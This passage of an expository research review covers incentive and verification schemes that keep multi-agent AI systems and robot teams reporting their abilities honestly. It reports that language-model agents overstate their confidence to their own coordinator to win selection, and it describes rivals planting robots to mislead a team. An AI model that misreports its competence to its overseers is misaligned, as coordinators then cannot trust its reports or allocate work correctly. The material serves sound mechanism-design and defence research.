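With *b* at 0.04 and *η* at 1, an agent gains by overstating by anything up to 0.2. Quadrupling *η* halves this to 0.1. But an agent only 0.01 short of the cut-off still gains unless *η* is at least 400, and for any finite *η*, an agent close enough to the cut-off gains by exaggerating. Like the decisive member of a mob, an agent just below the cut-off can change the outcome with a small change in its signal. But it also takes the place of a better contributor and misleads its own side, which a weak bird in a mob does not do.

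Zhou and colleagues propose cancelling the reward for being selected. In a second experiment, the agents could look up the expected payoff of each possible report. With the accuracy score alone, 75.3% crossed the cut-off, more than when they had to judge the payoffs themselves. When the system also deducted the value of selection from the agents it selected, 2.1% crossed. The figure was 0.8% in a more elaborate version that also penalized agents for displacing others and rewarded them if an audit found their contribution useful.

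The deduction works only if the designer knows what selection is worth to an agent. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of a 5% error in this value, using a program that chose the most profitable reports. With this error, the more elaborate version selected the same agents as it would have with honest reports for only 46.5% of queries, and the simpler version did so for about 15%. Neither version accounts for rewards from outside the system or for agents that collude.

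A designer might instead set the cut-off higher than the job requires. Suppose a job needs a robot with at least 50% of its battery charge, robots report their own charge, and a robot benefits from overstating it by up to 15 percentage points. A cut-off of 50% would admit robots with as little as 35% charge, while a cut-off of 65% would admit only robots that can do the job.

Robots still overstate under the higher cut-off. Those with between 50% and 65% now have a reason to exaggerate, and a dishonest robot with 51% gets in while an honest one with 60% stays out. The margin also depends on how much selection is worth. If its value quadruples, robots gain by overstating by up to 30 points, and those with 35% get in again. Similarly, a team that needs six working robots could wait until seven report that they are ready. It can then tolerate one false report, but the incentive to report falsely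 moves from the sixth robot to the seventh.

Replacing the cut-off with a gradual reward would change who exaggerates. If each additional unit of reported confidence raised an agent's reward by *g*, its best overstatement would be *g*/(2*η*). With *g* at 0.1 and *η* at 1, every agent with room to do so would overstate by 0.05, whereas a hard cut-off gives only a few agents a reason to exaggerate, by as much as they need to reach it. If all agents overstate equally, their order stays the same, and a coordinator that knows *g* and *η* can correct the reports.

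### Checks and penalties

How many claims does a designer have to check? Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, answer this for students who mark their own home exam and prefer higher grades. The teacher can make some of them retake it under supervision. A student who reports a score *t* above a chosen level *γ* faces a check with probability

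(*t* − *γ*)/(*t* + *ξ*),

and gets a grade of −*ξ* if the check shows that the report was false. Anyone who reports *γ* or less gets *γ* without a check. The table shows the chance of a check when *γ* is 0.5.

| Reported score | Caught cheats get 0 (*ξ* = 0) | Caught cheats get −1 (*ξ* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 17% | 6% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 14% |
| 0.90 | 44% | 21% |

The teacher must check larger claims more often because a cheat gains more from them. At each of these rates, a student who exaggerates expects a grade of 0.5, no better than an honest report would earn. A harsher penalty allows the teacher to check fewer students. The scheme favours weak students, since one who would score 0.2 gets 0.5. Lowering *γ* reduces this error but requires more checks.

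A hawk would respond to a harsher penalty by testing less, so bluffing would not fall for long. A designer can instead commit to a testing rate in advance. If the designer kept to that rate and made the penalty harsh enough that bluffing lost on average, agents that respond to payoffs would stop bluffing. The designer would then be paying for tests that found no bluffs. Anyone who cut back the tests to save money would be acting like the hawk, and bluffing would return.

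A check corrects what the team believes about the agent it examines, even if no penalty follows, while a penalty gives the team no information but can keep agents honest when nobody checks them. Penalties may not deter a language model that responds unreliably to payoffs, so a designer who doubts the model's response should rely more on checks. Checks may also help less than expected. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, the clearest benefit of adding verification was less variable results rather than higher average efficiency.

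Rare checks also make more of an agent's payment depend on each check. Zhou and colleagues chose contributions to audit at random, regardless of the reported confidence, and scaled up the payments that depended on an audit to make up for the audits they skipped. When they audited only 10%, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as with full auditing in the web task and 30 times as high in a database task. Their proof of honesty assumes that agents care only about the average payment. Meir and colleagues' simplest scheme assumes that a check always reveals the true score. If a good agent can fail a check by bad luck, an honest agent will sometimes receive a harsh penalty.

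### Signals that are harder for a weak agent

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and nothing enforces it. According to earlier theory summarised in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), such messages can still be informative when interests are sufficiently aligned, and reputation or repeated dealings can make them credible. Cheap talk may be enough for a team of robots with one owner, but probably not for agents that work for different companies.

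*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) proposes that agents support their messages with structured reasoning that the receiver can partly verify, as a way to get more trust than cheap talk provides without costly signals. Verification is essential because a language model can write a false explanation about as easily as a true one. By the logic of the handicap principle, a long explanation is a poor signal of ability if incompetent agents can produce it as easily as competent ones.

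A sample task would be a better signal. An agent that claims it can repair a database could first repair a small one whose fault the coordinator already knows. This takes a competent agent little effort, while an incompetent one will probably fail or use much more computing time. This deters bluffing only if the agent, or whoever decides whether to deploy it, loses something by the failure or the extra computing time. The sample must also resemble the real job, or the coordinator will select agents that are good only at samples.

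Reputation is another way to discourage bluffing when the same agents meet repeatedly. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a simulation of 20 agents and 100 tasks over 50 rounds, in which agents that reported their abilities truthfully and kept a good reputation received more valuable work. Agents' skills also matched their tasks better over the rounds. Reputation gives less protection when an operator can replace a discredited agent with a fresh copy under a new name.

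### Planted robots

A rival can exploit a team's thresholds by planting robots inside it. In simulations by Pettinati and colleagues, each member of the target team started to follow other robots once it saw enough of them moving fast. In one team of twelve, this threshold ranged from one to seven robots. A rival leader on its own typically drew none of the twelve to its chosen place. It drew a median of 42% of the team with one planted robot helping and 100% with two.

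If every robot could have seen all the others, the leader should have succeeded alone. One robot would have followed the leader, two more would have followed that pair, and the movement would have spread to the rest. But robots could see only others that were nearby and in view, so the planted robots probably passed the movement between robots that could not see each other. The planted robots made no difference in teams whose members all needed to see only one or two fast robots, because the leader was usually enough. They also failed when a large obstacle hid the leader from them.

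Arkin's laboratory has since developed counter-agents that watch for a group of robots moving off together, get ahead of it and drive the misled robots back. With enough counter-agents, few of the misled robots reached the rival's destination. The method worked less well when the leader took a more erratic path, because the counter-agents had to predict where the group was going.

A robot planted in a team by a rival adds to the number of team-mates that seem to have decided to move, just as a weak bird adds to the number of opponents a predator sees. Unlike the bird, the robot doesn't exaggerate its strength. A team could defend itself by counting only robots that prove their membership with a secret code, but this would not help if the rival captured a robot that had the code.

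### Protecting the team's own information

Even a successful bluff against an outsider can harm the team if its own members believe it. Suppose that six robots, two of them with nearly flat batteries, bluff an intruder into leaving. A planner that believes the bluff then sends two robots to another site, expecting to keep four that can fight. If it picks them at random, there is a 40% chance that it sends two charged robots and keeps only two. The robots did not mean to deceive the planner, but it no longer knows which of them can fight. Hammond and colleagues note that private information can lead to coordination failures even among agents that share a goal.

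A bird that dives at a hawk shows the same behaviour to the hawk and to its flock. Robots can send each audience a different signal, displaying strength to an intruder while reporting their true battery levels to their planner in encrypted messages. This works only if the intruder cannot read the messages and the planner uses them instead of the display.

Language-model agents may be harder to keep honest with each other while they bluff outsiders. An agent instructed to exaggerate to outsiders might also exaggerate to its colleagues, and neither Shi and colleagues' experiment nor Zhou and colleagues' tests whether it would. Zhou and colleagues do show that agents misreport to their own coordinator when doing so gives them an advantage. A private channel is therefore not enough to keep reports honest if agents compete through it. For example, if robots that report low batteries charge first,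 a robot that responds to this reward will understate its charge to the planner, much as a healthy chick begs for food.
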